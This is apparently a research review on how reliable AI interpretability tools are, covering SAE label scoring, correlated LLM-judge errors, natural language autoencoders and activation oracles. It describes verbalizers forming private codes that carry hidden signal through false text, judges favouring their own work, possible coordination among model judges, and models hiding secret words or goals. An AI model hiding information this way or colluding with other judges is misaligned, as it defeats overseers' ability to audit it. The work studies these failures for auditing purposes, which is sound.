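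Changing the draw also shifted most features' scores in the same direction. Pythia's average simulation score was 0.52 on one draw and −0.12 on another. If each feature had received its own random excerpts, the random variation would have nearly cancelled out over some 240 features, and the averages would have differed by a few hundredths. The five draws also rank in the same order on Apertus, a different model with different features. Something that the features in each draw shared, perhaps the choice of test texts, must have caused the shift. Testing more features would not average it out, but comparing two SAEs on the same draw might cancel it.

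This shared shift lowers the ICC. However, a rough calculation from the published averages and standard deviations suggests that removing it would raise the simulation figures only to about 0.12 and 0.04, so the scores of individual features were also unstable.

Fuzzing scores had poor repeatability throughout, even when only the wording changed. The researchers conclude that fuzzing responds to surface wording and advise against relying on it alone. The scores may also have varied too little between features to give a high ICC. In the paraphrase test they averaged about 0.56 on Pythia and 0.52 on Apertus, where guessing gives 0.5. If nearly all features scored close to guessing, they also scored close to each other, which tends to lower the ICC.

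### Pipeline or architecture

Researchers often use these scores to compare SAE designs, so the study also included three architectures. The next table shows the percentage of the variation due to each of the five sources, again with Pythia first.

| Score | Corpus | Draw | Explainer | Paraphrase | Architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 38 / 39 | 50 / 47 | 5 / 5 | 4 / 5 | 2 / 3 |
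| Detection | 60 / 46 | 20 / 17 | 11 / 9 | 8 / 13 | 1 / 15 |
| Fuzzing | 48 / 29 | 11 / 8 | 11 / 6 | 29 / 57 | 0 / 0 |
| Purity | 24 / 23 | 63 / 62 | 7 / 9 | 7 / 5 | 0 / 1 |

Architecture accounts for very little of the variation in scores, except for detection on Apertus. If two papers report different scores for two SAE designs but also used different texts and draws, the designs may not have caused any of the difference.

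The exact percentages are less reliable. The paper's main text gives the draw's share of simulation on Pythia as 59%, but its appendix, which the table is based on, gives 50%. The shares also add up to about 100% without counting differences between features, so they show only how the five sources compare with each other. They also depend on what the researchers chose to vary, since two explainers of similar ability will differ less than web text and computer code.

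Agreement across corpora can be low even when the scoring is reliable, because a feature with a narrow meaning should score differently on texts where that meaning is rare. The explainer described one Pythia feature in terms of bacteria and infection when given excerpts from the Pile, and in terms of computer viruses when given code. Both descriptions may be right. This explanation is less convincing for the Pile and C4, which are similar, yet the researchers report that their lists of top-scoring simulation features overlapped no more than chance would predict.

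### Steady averages, changing lists

Averages can hide all this. Pythia's average detection score stayed between 0.61 and 0.63 over the five draws, which looks reassuring. But someone who wants to study the ten best-explained features needs to know which ones they are. The study measures the overlap of two top-ten lists, A and B, by the Jaccard index, the number of features on both lists divided by the number on at least one:

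J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

It then divides J by the value expected for random lists. For detection on Pythia, J after a new draw was about twice the chance level, but the overlap was still small. The lists of ten shared about 0.9 features on average, compared with 0.4 for random lists drawn from some 240 features. For simulation, the overlap was slightly below chance. After a paraphrase instead of a new draw, the detection lists shared about nine of their ten features.

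The researchers recommend repeating an evaluation over several draws, and being cautious if the ICC is below 0.5 or the overlap is less than twice the level expected by chance. Comparing the labels from different runs does not replace these repeated evaluations, because the labels stayed similar while their scores changed.

They also say that they tested reliability (whether scores are consistent) and not validity (whether scores capture how interpretable a feature is). Scores can have a high ICC and still be consistently wrong. Detection's ICC of 0.85 under a change of explainer shows that two models' labels received similar scores, but both models had read the same ten excerpts, all from the strong end of the feature's range. If those excerpts were misleading, both labels could be too narrow in the same way.

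### Agreement as a stand-in for a standard

Without reference labels, some researchers check models against each other. Kim and colleagues do this in DECODE, an interactive tool for diagnosing bad labels. They took the idea from qualitative research, in which several people categorize the same material and compare results. Three explainers (Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite) each labelled 16,384 SAE features of Gemma 2 9B. Every label then received fuzzing, detection and embedding scores.

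To measure consensus, the software splits the labels into phrases and groups them by meaning. A phrase scores 1 if its group includes phrases from all three explainers, ½ if from two, and 0 if from only one. Each explainer counts equally, however much it wrote. If two explainers labelled feature 5,021 (the invented feature for lengths of time) "cooking times" and the third labelled it "lengths of time", the consensus would be (½ + ½ + 0)/3, or 0.33. If all three wrote "cooking times", the consensus would be 1, even though the label would be too narrow.

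Kim and colleagues added the scores and three human experts because explainers may share biases. The experts sorted features into five categories: those that were well explained, those whose labels missed a surface pattern such as spelling, those whose labels missed the context, those with no coherent pattern, and those that split a concept arbitrarily with another feature. In one arbitrary split, a feature was active on words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but not on "state", which had its own feature. The labels were faithful to each feature, so even complete agreement about them would not have revealed the problem.

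The researchers compared the results with one team member's judgements on 233 features, made after consulting a language model's reasoning about each. They don't call these judgements ground truth. Measured against them, a rule based only on scores correctly identified 10% of the features with no coherent pattern and classed 58% of them as well explained. In their sessions, the experts correctly identified 67% to 87% of these features.

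Across all five categories, however, individual experts scored 0.37 to 0.41, little better than the rule's 0.36, on a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms. Each expert had sorted only about a hundred features by hand, and a classifier trained on those examples sorted the rest. The hand-sorted features scored 0.60 to 0.65, while those sorted by the classifier scored 0.23 to 0.29. Human judgement was better than scores for identifying incoherent features, but the classifier couldn't extend that judgement to thousands of other features.

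Agreement between explainers may also influence the people who check it. One expert read the explainers' shared phrases before the excerpts and later reversed three decisions. The two who read the excerpts first showed no such effect. Three people provide only weak evidence, but reading the excerpts first takes no extra work.

### What averaging can remove

Averaging several judges reduces their random errors by an amount that depends on how far they make the same ones. Let each of k judges have an error with variance s², and let r be the correlation between the errors of any two. The variance of their average error is

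Var = (1/k²) · [k s² + k(k − 1) r s²] = s² (1 + (k − 1) r) / k

because squaring the sum gives k terms for single judges and k(k − 1) for pairs. If the errors are independent, r is 0, and three judges have a third of one judge's variance. If r is 0.5, they have s²(1 + 2 × 0.5)/3, or two thirds. Ten judges would have 0.55 of it, and no number of judges could get below half, because the formula approaches r s² as k grows.

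One can also express this as an effective number of independent judges:

k_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1) r)

Three judges with r = 0.5 are worth 1.5, and a thousand are worth just under 2.

These formulas cover only errors that vary from case to case. If all the judges share a constant error b, averaging doesn't reduce it. A constant error doesn't affect the correlation r either, so it can be present even when r is low. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) makes the related point that language models, which learn from overlapping texts by similar methods, can agree closely with each other while all missing something that matters to people.

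### How far models share errors

Several recent studies have measured r, mostly for models that grade or compare answers. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and took the majority answer of 100 people as correct. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had models choose between two responses from a dataset that records which one is better.

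| Study | Judges | Average error correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | 9, from seven model families | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Hossain and colleagues | 10 (five small open models, two prompts each) | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues | 3 (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.5) | 0.56 | 1.4 |

Kohli's nine judges agreed unanimously on 319 of 1,000 items and were wrong on 9.1% of those, whereas independent judges would have been wrong on about 0.02%. Some of these errors may be reasonable readings, since the items deliberately include sentences that people disagree about. But even on items where at least 80% of people gave the same answer, the nine judges were equivalent to only 2.7 independent judges.

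Using models from different companies helped little. The most correlated pair in the panel was Claude and Gemini, at 0.60. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the average correlation from 0.39 to 0.46. On two of three datasets, the best single judge was clearly more accurate than the panel's vote.

Human panels were about twice as independent in the same study, but this comparison is weaker because Kohli simulated the panels. He drew answers at random from everything people had said about each item, which removes any habits that particular people share. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reported that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, against a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. This comparison also needs care, because the human range comes from earlier work and a surprising outcome on any question will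 push every forecaster's error in the same direction.

More accurate models seem to share more of their errors, even when they come from different companies and have different architectures. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports this pattern in a study of more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third expected from random guessing. A judge that shares a model's mistake marks it as correct, so judges overrated models less accurate than themselves and underrated more accurate ones. The researchers advise calibrating each pairing of judge and model on questions with known answers.

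A panel of highly correlated judges can still be accurate. The three leading models that Hossain and colleagues tested were right 93% of the time by majority vote. A mixed panel of eleven, with an effective number of 3.8 independent judges, was right 91.5% of the time on the same responses. The effective number measures how much information the extra votes add, and three excellent judges whose votes add little to each other's may still beat a more varied group.

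### Models that grade their own work

A shared error is more worrying when the judge also produced the work. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026), models judged outputs against criteria that a program could verify. When an output failed a criterion, judges could be over 50% more likely to wrongly pass it if the output was their own. Using several judges reduced this bias but didn't eliminate it. On a medical benchmark with more subjective criteria, the bias shifted models' scores by up to 10 points.

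The size of this effect is hard to measure without a reference, because a judge's own output may really be better. *Play Favorites* (2025) therefore models a judge's score as

judge's score = β × reference score + γ

plus random error, where γ applies only to the judge's own outputs. Without the reference score, one can't tell γ from quality. The bias can also go the other way. On one benchmark in *UDA* (2025), it ranged from −38% to +90%, so some models rated their own answers lower than other judges did. And excluding a judge's own work may not be enough, since *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites earlier findings that judges also favour models that behave like them.

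In DECODE, Llama 3.1 70B wrote one of the three labels for each feature and also scored the labels. Kim and colleagues argue that classification questions limit the resulting bias, but the judges that Pombal and colleagues studied were still biased when they gave yes-or-no verdicts. A better defence is that the subject model's activations determine whether the scorer's answers are right, so Llama can't simply pass its own label, though its own wording may still be easier for it to apply.

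*The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026) found that three judges agreed with each other on 93% to 99% of short answers about early literacy, in English and Kiswahili, and showed no meaningful preference for models from their own company. Short answers probably leave less room for taste than most grading does. On judgements such as cultural sensitivity, however, *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found what the technicians would call good repeatability and poor reproducibility, with judges that were fairly consistent with themselves but disagreed substantially with each other.

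### Measuring the overlap

None of these studies measured how often explainers make the same mistakes about units. Explainers' errors might be less correlated than graders' errors, because there are many more ways to write a wrong label than to choose a wrong answer. But they might be more correlated, because explainers often read the same excerpts. Models could also agree because they coordinate, and their agreement alone wouldn't reveal this.

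Even a low measured correlation between judges does not guarantee that a panel is reliable. In one experiment, Hossain and colleagues reversed some of the reference answers so that judges with a known preference for responses in a certain position led the majority to the wrong answer. Among the cases with the strongest majorities, the share of correct decisions fell to 79%. Yet the panel looked more independent, because the correlation between the judges' votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07 and the panel's effective number rose from 3.4 to 6.0. The researchers advise testing any panel on trusted examples, and their own methods need about 100 of them. For explainers, a trusted example would be a unit whose correct label is already known.

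## Interpreters trained to reconstruct activations

An activation verbalizer turns an activation vector, the subject model's whole state at one layer and one token, into text. Unlike most explainers, it works without excerpts. Some verbalizers are paired with a reconstructor, which turns the text back into a vector. The closer that vector is to the original, the higher the text's score. Scoring requires no correct labels, so the shortage of reference labels would matter much less if the score measured accuracy.

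### From a vector to text and back

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, Anthropic, May 2026) introduced the best-known interpreter of this kind, the natural language autoencoder (NLA). Like an SAE, an NLA converts an activation into a more readable form and then reconstructs the activation from it, but it uses a few short paragraphs of English instead of a list of feature strengths. A verbalizer writes the text, and a reconstructor rebuilds the activation from the text alone. Both start as copies of the subject model.

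Training begins with a warm start. Without one, the verbalizer wrote nonsense, because it had never processed a middle-layer activation in place of a word. The researchers cut off snippets of text at random points, recorded the subject model's activation at the last token, and asked Claude Opus 4.5 what a language model must be "thinking about" there. Claude saw the text but not the activation, so its answers were educated guesses. The verbalizer learned to write Claude's answer from the activation, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activation from that answer.

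The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out different outputs and training makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. The verbalizer writes several explanations z of an activation h. The reconstructor turns each into a vector AR(z), and the reward is, apart from a rescaling,

r = −‖h − AR(z)‖²

which is highest when the two vectors coincide. At the same time, the reconstructor trains on these explanations to bring AR(z) closer to h. A penalty keeps the verbalizer's writing close to the style of the warm start, since the reward alone doesn't call for readable English.

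The usual measure of success is the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − AR(z)‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the mean activation. If guessing the mean every time gives an average squared error of 0.50 and the reconstructor's is 0.15, the FVE is 0.70. The warm start typically reached 0.3 to 0.4, and the finished NLAs for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

### What the reward leaves out

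The reward depends on how well the vector is reconstructed, not on whether the text is true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that the objective doesn't even require the text to be related in meaning to the activation. Training can therefore bring the two models into agreement without ever checking whether the text describes the activation correctly.

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, distinguish identifying a state from explaining what it does. Their example is an explanation that a state is active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that it is the model deciding to soften bad news. The first claim identifies the state and may be all the reconstructor needs. The second describes what the state does. Replacing it with a false account, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would change the score only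 as far as the new words moved the reconstructed vector. A false account with similar wording could score just as well.

This shows that a high score doesn't guarantee a true explanation, but true explanations might still be the easiest way to get one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found some evidence for this. They tested NLAs in five settings where they could anticipate what an activation should contain, and the explanations became more informative as FVE rose. Some gains were small, such as the rise from 83% to 86% on classification for the Claude Opus 4.6 NLA. They also note that a language model given the full input text would probably do well on all five tests, so the results are more useful for comparing NLAs than for showing that an NLA is needed.

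### How often the explanations are false

Claims about the input text can be checked against the text itself. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the Opus 4.6 NLA on ordinary documents, then had Claude Haiku 4.5 split each explanation into claims and judge whether the text supported them. Claims about themes were supported more often than claims about specifics. Researchers who later tested the method give the figures as 64% for themes, 28% for named entities and 24% for details such as alleged quotations. Most false claims were still related to the text. For example, one explanation for a passage about Korean historical records included the false claim that the text referred to the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*.

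That example also shows a limit of using the text as the reference. The *Joseon Wangjo Sillok* is a real set of royal annals, and a model reading about Korean records might well represent it without seeing its name. The claim would then be true of the activation even though it is false of the text. Judging explanations by the text therefore leaves some uncertainty about what counts as a false claim, although this can hardly excuse invented quotations.

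Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for signs that distinguish true claims from false ones. They deleted one claim at a time and reconstructed the activation again. Deleting a true claim raised the error more than deleting a false one, and deleting a related false claim raised it more than deleting an unrelated one. Both differences were noisy, so the reconstructor is only a weak check on any single claim. Šekrst and Geld argue that this order fits a score that rewards closeness to the right region, since such a score gives related falsehoods more credit than unrelated ones.

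The researchers also ran the NLA on the last ten tokens of each text and found that a claim was more likely to be true if it appeared in the explanations for earlier tokens too. This result is useful because they checked it against a reference instead of assuming that agreement implies truth. But it covers only claims about the text. A verbalizer that habitually described models as cautious or suspicious would also repeat this at many tokens, and the description couldn't be checked against any passage of text.

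If true claims help reconstruction more than false ones, training should gradually remove the false ones, but the rate of false claims about the text stayed roughly flat. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) reran the method on three open models. An index of confabulation and writing defects rose along with FVE, with correlations of 0.78 to 0.96. These correlations are weaker evidence than they appear, because any two quantities that both rise during training will correlate, and the index includes writing defects, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had already seen worsen. But the share of unsupported or contradicted claims also rose when measured separately, by up to 11 percentage points.

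Lek and colleagues also tested the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models. For each NLA, more than 75% of the claims in its explanations were unsupported or contradicted by the text. Yet from the explanations alone, another model could pick the true continuation of a text out of ten candidates at least 96% of the time, so an explanation can be very informative to a reader who doesn't assume its claims are true. For example, one source text gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. An explanation from the NLA for Qwen2.5-7B gave the names Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell. All three are wrong, but two end much like "Grizzell", and the explanation correctly conveys that the text is revealing someone's real name.

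### A warm start on false summaries

Because Claude's guesses start the process, researchers tested what happens when they are bad, using Qwen2.5-7B and Anthropic's released code. They trained one NLA normally, as a control, and another on descriptions that Claude wrote under instructions to make every statement false. For a text about a Latin American textile workshop, for example, Claude wrote that the craft came from 14th-century Portuguese fishing villages.

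Claude Opus 4.8 then judged the claims in each NLA's explanations of 1,000 new texts. It gave partial credit for partly true claims, so the percentages below are average scores.

| | Normal warm start | False warm start |
|---|---|---|
| FVE after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE after reinforcement learning | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims after reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 0.7% |

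"Plausible" here means true of the text. The NLA with the false start reconstructed activations almost as well as the control, with an FVE only 0.02 lower, even though 99.3% of its claims were implausible. The control made about eleven times as many plausible claims, though reinforcement learning had cut that number by almost two thirds.

Training did remove some kinds of nonsense. In a side experiment, every description from Claude ended with the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed." The verbalizer learned to add the sentence every time, then dropped it completely within the first 12% of reinforcement learning. The reward eliminates text like this, which takes up limited space without helping to reconstruct the activation. But a false statement can survive if it varies with the activation, because it can then help with reconstruction.

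The researchers suggest two reasons why such untruthful text can still be used to reconstruct activations. First, Claude nearly always quoted the last word of the snippet correctly, even when the rest was invented, and the final paragraph, which describes that last token, matters most for reconstruction. An NLA trained on final paragraphs alone reached an FVE of 0.67. Second, the false claims may follow a pattern. If texts about crafts reliably produce false claims about fishing villages, the reconstructor can learn to map "fishing villages" to "crafts".

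The experiment used one small, fairly old model and 20,000 documents, a fifth as many as Anthropic used. The judge was a language model from the same family as the one that wrote the descriptions, but its strictness seems about right. Lek and colleagues used a different judge, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, and found support for 7% of the claims made by Anthropic's released NLA for the same subject model and 16% of those made by their own rerun. Larger models may do much better. The Opus 4.6 NLA made far more true claims than either Qwen NLA, despite an FVE of only 0.61. FVE is hard to compare across subject models, but this result is another reason not to use it as a measure of truth.

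### Changing one claim at a time

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, tested whether reconstruction depends on the specific claims in an explanation at all. The subject was again Anthropic's released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. A language model picked out 1,517 specific claims, and another changed each one to a false alternative while leaving the rest of the explanation alone. Dingeto scored the explanation before and after with

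r̃ = (cos(ĥ, h) − floor) / (1 − floor)

where ĥ is the reconstructed vector, cos is the cosine similarity, and floor is the average similarity to activations from other texts. The score is 0 for a reconstruction no better than a mismatched one and 1 for a perfect one. If changing the claim lowered the score by more than 0.05, the claim counted as grounded, meaning that the reconstruction depended on it.

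The unaltered explanations had an average score of 0.84, but only 2.1% of their specific claims were grounded. A stricter threshold gave 1.6%, and a looser one gave 4.2%. If an auditor read in an explanation that a text mentioned a certain person, changing the name would usually make no meaningful difference to the score.

The 2% is a lower bound because the reconstructor isn't very sensitive. In a control, a related test detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. If the claim test missed grounded claims at the same rate, the true figure would be about 7.5%, but this correction is crude because topics and specific facts may behave differently. Bad edits could also make the figure too high. With one editing model, only 68% of edits changed only the intended claim, and the unintended changes made claims look about seven times as grounded as they were. Dingeto used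 a different editor, whose edits were valid 99% of the time.

Dingeto argues that so few claims matter because most of the details are not in the activation. A probe, a simple classifier trained to read one kind of fact from activations, recovered specific facts about one-third as well as it recovered general subject matter. The verbalizer has learned from Claude to write in specifics, so it supplies a name even when the vector contains only the general idea of "a person's real name".

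### Private codes

The verbalizer and the reconstructor might also develop a code of their own. To look for one, Dingeto trained small models on artificial stories, so that the content of their activations would be known. Each story fills in a template with a name, a place, an object, an activity and an ending. Dingeto read the activation after the object and before the activity, so it could not contain the activity or the ending except by chance.

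In one story, Mia was in a forest with a compass, and later juggled and found a bead. The NLA's explanation described her at the market with a mirror, and later painting and finding a shell. The explanation's reconstruction score was 0.94.

| Word in the explanation | True? | Fall in score when changed |
|---|---|---|
| "Mia" | yes | 0.01 |
| "market" | no | 0.10 |
| "mirror" | no | 0.11 |
| "paint" | no | 0.14 |
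| "shell" | no | 0.00 |

The reconstruction depended on three false words and hardly at all on the one true word. Dingeto calls such words private codes. The reconstructor presumably got some information about the activation from "market", but not that the story took place at a market. "Paint" is the oddest because it describes an event the subject model had not yet reached. Codes like these appeared in all five runs with standard training.

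To confirm that the codes were private, Dingeto swapped in an independent reconstructor that had never trained on this verbalizer's explanations. In the slots with codes, the share of words that reconstruction depended on fell from 53–89% to 8–23%, so the codes were not reproducible in the metrological sense. True words kept their effect, which indicates that the new reconstructor wasn't simply worse.

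Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes in the Claude NLAs and found little sign of any. FVE fell only slightly when they paraphrased explanations, reordered their points or translated them into French. It fell a lot when they compressed an explanation to two or three sentences or removed contradictory claims, but both changes remove information as well as altering the wording. The drop after removing contradictory claims is still a problem for the method, because two contradictory claims cannot both be true, so some of what helped the reconstructor was probably false.

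The two sets of results are compatible because they come from tests for different things. Paraphrasing would expose a code that lies in word order, punctuation or an unusual choice of synonym, but not one in which "market" stands for something else, since "bazaar" or "marché" could carry the same signal. Dingeto also paraphrased the released Qwen NLA's explanations, and they kept 89% of their score, whereas masking their content words left only 4%. Dingeto concludes that this NLA relies on the general meaning of its text. But an NLA that Dingeto trained on Pythia-160M, a small model that learned from real text, showed the same pattern as the NLAs for the artificial stories. Reconstruction depended on 48% of the words it stated, although only 6% were true. Whether a Claude NLA has codes at the level of meaning remains open, and swapping its reconstructor would test this more directly than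 further paraphrasing.

### Training on questions with known answers

Activation oracles are trained to answer questions about activations rather than to reconstruct them. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models on about a million examples with known answers. Some questions were about hidden instructions to the subject model, such as what tone to adopt. Others were yes-or-no questions about the text, such as whether a film review was positive, or questions about which words came just before or after the activations.

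These answers give an oracle a training signal based on truth, which an NLA lacks. But users want to ask about things whose answers nobody knows, and an oracle trained on film reviews may be wrong about a hidden goal. Karvonen and colleagues therefore tested their oracle on tasks far from its training. In one, the subject models gave hints about a secret word without stating it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals.

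An oracle doesn't indicate which of its answers belong to the 21%. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, compared ways to estimate how likely an answer is to be correct, using four oracles and 6,000 samples for each. Asking the oracle for its confidence as a number was useless. When the secret word was "blue", one oracle reported 100% for both a correct and an incorrect answer, and on average its stated confidence was higher when it was wrong. Asking the same question twenty times and using the share of answers that agreed worked better, giving 75% for the correct answer and 10% for the incorrect one. If the auditor could list the possible words in advance, scoring each one directly worked better still.

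This is probability calibration. It needed known answers, but five secret words were enough to tune the sampling. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, found a similar benefit from checking whether samples agreed. Their oracle named the secret word correctly 46.6% of the time overall, and 94.3% of the time when at least eight of ten samples agreed, which happened in fewer than a fifth of cases. Neither result shows that the same threshold would work for questions about hidden goals.

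Bauer and colleagues also found an error that resembles a measurement offset. On a test for sycophancy, an oracle's yes-or-no answers were 50% accurate, no better than guessing, because it answered "No" almost regardless of the question. But the gap between its scores for "Yes" and "No" still separated the cases well, with an AUC of 0.83. As with the thermometer that read 1.4 degrees too high, a correction could recover the usable information, given some cases with known answers.

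### Reading the input instead of the model

An auditor may learn nothing about the subject model from a verbalizer's correct answer. An activation contains much of the text that produced it, so the verbalizer could recover that text and answer as any reader would, without using the subject model's interpretation of it. Researchers call this text inversion.

If a subject model has wrongly learned that Korea's currency is the yen, a faithful verbalizer should report "yen". A verbalizer that recovers the word "Korea" and fills in the currency from its own training would report "won", which is Korea's actual currency but not what the subject model learned.

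Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested this in three steps. First, they gave a model the original text and the question, without activations. Llama 3.1 8B answered 64% of questions correctly, averaged over six kinds of fact, the same as a verbalizer trained from that model. Ministral 8B scored 68% from the text alone, compared with 61% for its verbalizer. The benchmarks therefore could not show that a verbalizer extracted any information beyond the input text.

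They then trained another model to recover the text from the activations, and had an ordinary language model answer from the recovered text. This method did about as well as the verbalizer on most of the six kinds of fact, so inversion is workable in practice. They also tested cases where the verbalizer had information that the subject model lacked. The verbalizer often gave answers from its own knowledge as if they came from the activations.

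The same objection partly applies to NLAs. Their explanations sometimes quote the input verbatim, and the warm start trains them on descriptions that Claude wrote from the text alone. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reply that an NLA cannot copy everything, because its explanations are under 500 tokens and the inputs are often longer. That rules out complete inversion, but an explanation could still summarize the input.

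Better tests can rule out guessing from the text. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes one for models that keep a secret word. The user's prompt asks for a hint, but the researchers replace the model's reply with the same neutral text for every secret and take the activations from that text. Since the words are identical, any information an oracle recovers about the particular secret must come from the model's internal state. Ordinary hints don't allow this conclusion, because someone could guess "moon" from a hint about the night sky.

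Bauer and colleagues applied a similar idea to training. They split a subject model's written reasoning in two and trained the oracle on questions about the second part, using activations from the first. A language model chose questions that would be hard to answer from the first part's text but might be answerable from its activations. This change alone raised the oracle's score on their benchmark from 0.24 to 0.31, where 0 is chance, and several more changes raised it to 0.44. The researchers say their oracles still hallucinate frequently.

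### Changing the reward, the task or the subject model

Lek and colleagues trace part of the trouble with NLAs to the reward. A reconstructor has to name a single vector, so the best it can do is to aim at the average of all the activations that fit the explanation. If μ is that average and every vector has length 1, the smallest expected squared error is

2 − 2‖μ‖

Suppose an activation is equally likely to point north, south, east or west. The four directions average to zero, and the error is 2. A correct explanation of "east or west" rules out half the possibilities, but east and west also average to zero, so the error is still 2 even though the explanation is true and useful.

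Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation to clean up using the explanation. If the noisy copy lies between north and east, the explanation "east or west" is now enough for the reconstructor to identify east, so it earns a reward. The table shows the percentage of claims that the text contradicted or didn't support.

| Subject model | Anthropic's released NLA | Rerun of the original method | Flow-NLA |
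|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6 | 83.7 | 71.9 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 83.1 | 77.8 | 60.8 |
| Apertus v1.5 8B | none | 81.3 | 72.8 |

This is a real improvement, because the explanations were about as informative as before, but well over half the claims are still unsupported. Lek and colleagues acknowledge that their reward also favours text that predicts activations, whether or not the text is true, and that language models made all the judgements.

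In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) trained a verbalizer to reproduce the source text from an activation, using the original text as a reference during training. A separate model then answered questions from the reproduction. They generated several reproductions per activation and trained the verbalizer towards those that preserved the gist, the details, and the names and numbers. This method beat the strongest earlier one by up to 17.1 percentage points on questions about gist and 9.3 on questions about details.

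The intermediate text is easy to inspect, which helps to locate errors. However, in the configuration with the largest gain in gist, the share of highly repetitive outputs rose from 1.5% to 37%. The same model supplied the training rewards and scored the final answers, so some of the improvement may be specific to that judge. More fundamentally, the method improves text inversion. It reduces invented details about the input, but an auditor usually has the input already.

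Dingeto's remedy, RECAP, trains the subject model so that small classifiers can read chosen facts from its activations. On the artificial stories, new NLAs for these models stated the chosen facts correctly almost every time, and none of the five runs produced private codes. RECAP had a negligible effect on the subject model's own predictions.

The results were weaker on Pythia-160M. With RECAP, 44% of the words that a verbalizer reported from the text were actually in it, compared with 6% without RECAP, and reconstruction still relied on some of the false ones. Probes did better than the verbalizer. Dingeto used a new probe to rank the verbalizer's claims, and it separated true from false with an AUC of 0.96, compared with 0.82 without RECAP. In effect, facts that someone chose in advance serve as a reference for checking the verbalizer's claims.

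RECAP gave no advantage on words outside the chosen set, so it can't help with anything nobody thought to choose. Most of the benefit disappeared within 250 steps of further training without the classifiers. The model also may not use a fact that probes can read, since altering the activations where the probes read them barely changed its behavior.

### Reading for themes

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the public announcement of the method, says that an NLA's explanations can be wrong. It recommends reading them for themes instead of single claims, and confirming a finding with independent methods before fully trusting it. On this view, an NLA supplies hypotheses, and its error rate matters less because other methods will test them.

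Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used NLA explanations to investigate why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The explanations mentioned Russian long before the reply, and often before anything in the prompt suggested it. The researchers guessed that the training data might contain prompts that someone had translated into English without translating the answers. They searched the data and found such examples. Because the evidence for this conclusion was in the training data, it would hold even if many details in the explanations were false.

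The figures for the Opus 4.6 NLA support the preference for themes, since 64% is much higher than 24%. But about a third of thematic claims still lacked support, and themes are easier to get right partly because they rule out less. "Historical records" fits many texts, just as "animal" fitted every pet. The figures also come from claims about the input, which a reader can check without an NLA.

Šekrst and Geld object that the advice is soundest where people need it least. Researchers can trace a model's strange habit to its source by searching the training data or intervening on the model, but they have no record of the truth for a hidden goal or an unspoken suspicion of being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did test for such suspicion indirectly, by changing conditions that should make a model more or less suspicious, but they do not treat the resulting percentages as calibrated.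 Šekrst and Geld point out that researchers know the right answer about a hidden goal only when they have planted the goal themselves.

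## Reference standards: models whose correct explanation is known

Planting a goal in a model is one way to create a case with a known answer. Researchers have also built networks from programs, used explanations from published studies, and paid people to check labels one picture at a time. Any of these might be used to calibrate an interpreter, as a water bath at a known temperature is used to calibrate a thermometer. But an object needs more than a known value before a laboratory can calibrate an instrument on it.

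### What a reference material has to offer

Metrologists call such an object a reference material. Under the JCGM's entry *reference material*, it must be uniform and stable in the properties that matter, and someone must have established that it suits its intended use. The property can be nominal, as with a colour chart or a DNA compound containing a specified sequence. Calibration also requires an assigned value, so blood serum with an unknown amount of cholesterol can only be used to test repeatability. An authoritative body documents the value of a certified material, along with its uncertainty and traceability, according to IAS's *Calibration lab definitions* (2022).

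The value also has to come from somewhere other than the instrument under test, or the instrument's own mistakes would count as correct.

The least familiar requirement is commutability. Linsinger, Auclair and Deprez (2025), in *Commutability study on three CRMs evaluating their suitability for calibration*, explain that the same amount of a substance should produce the same response in different measuring systems, whether it is in the reference material or in a routine sample. Suppose a quick test for lead reads fresh blood correctly but reads freeze-dried blood 10% too low. A laboratory that calibrates the test on a freeze-dried standard will divide every later result by 0.9, making its results for patients' fresh blood 11% too high.

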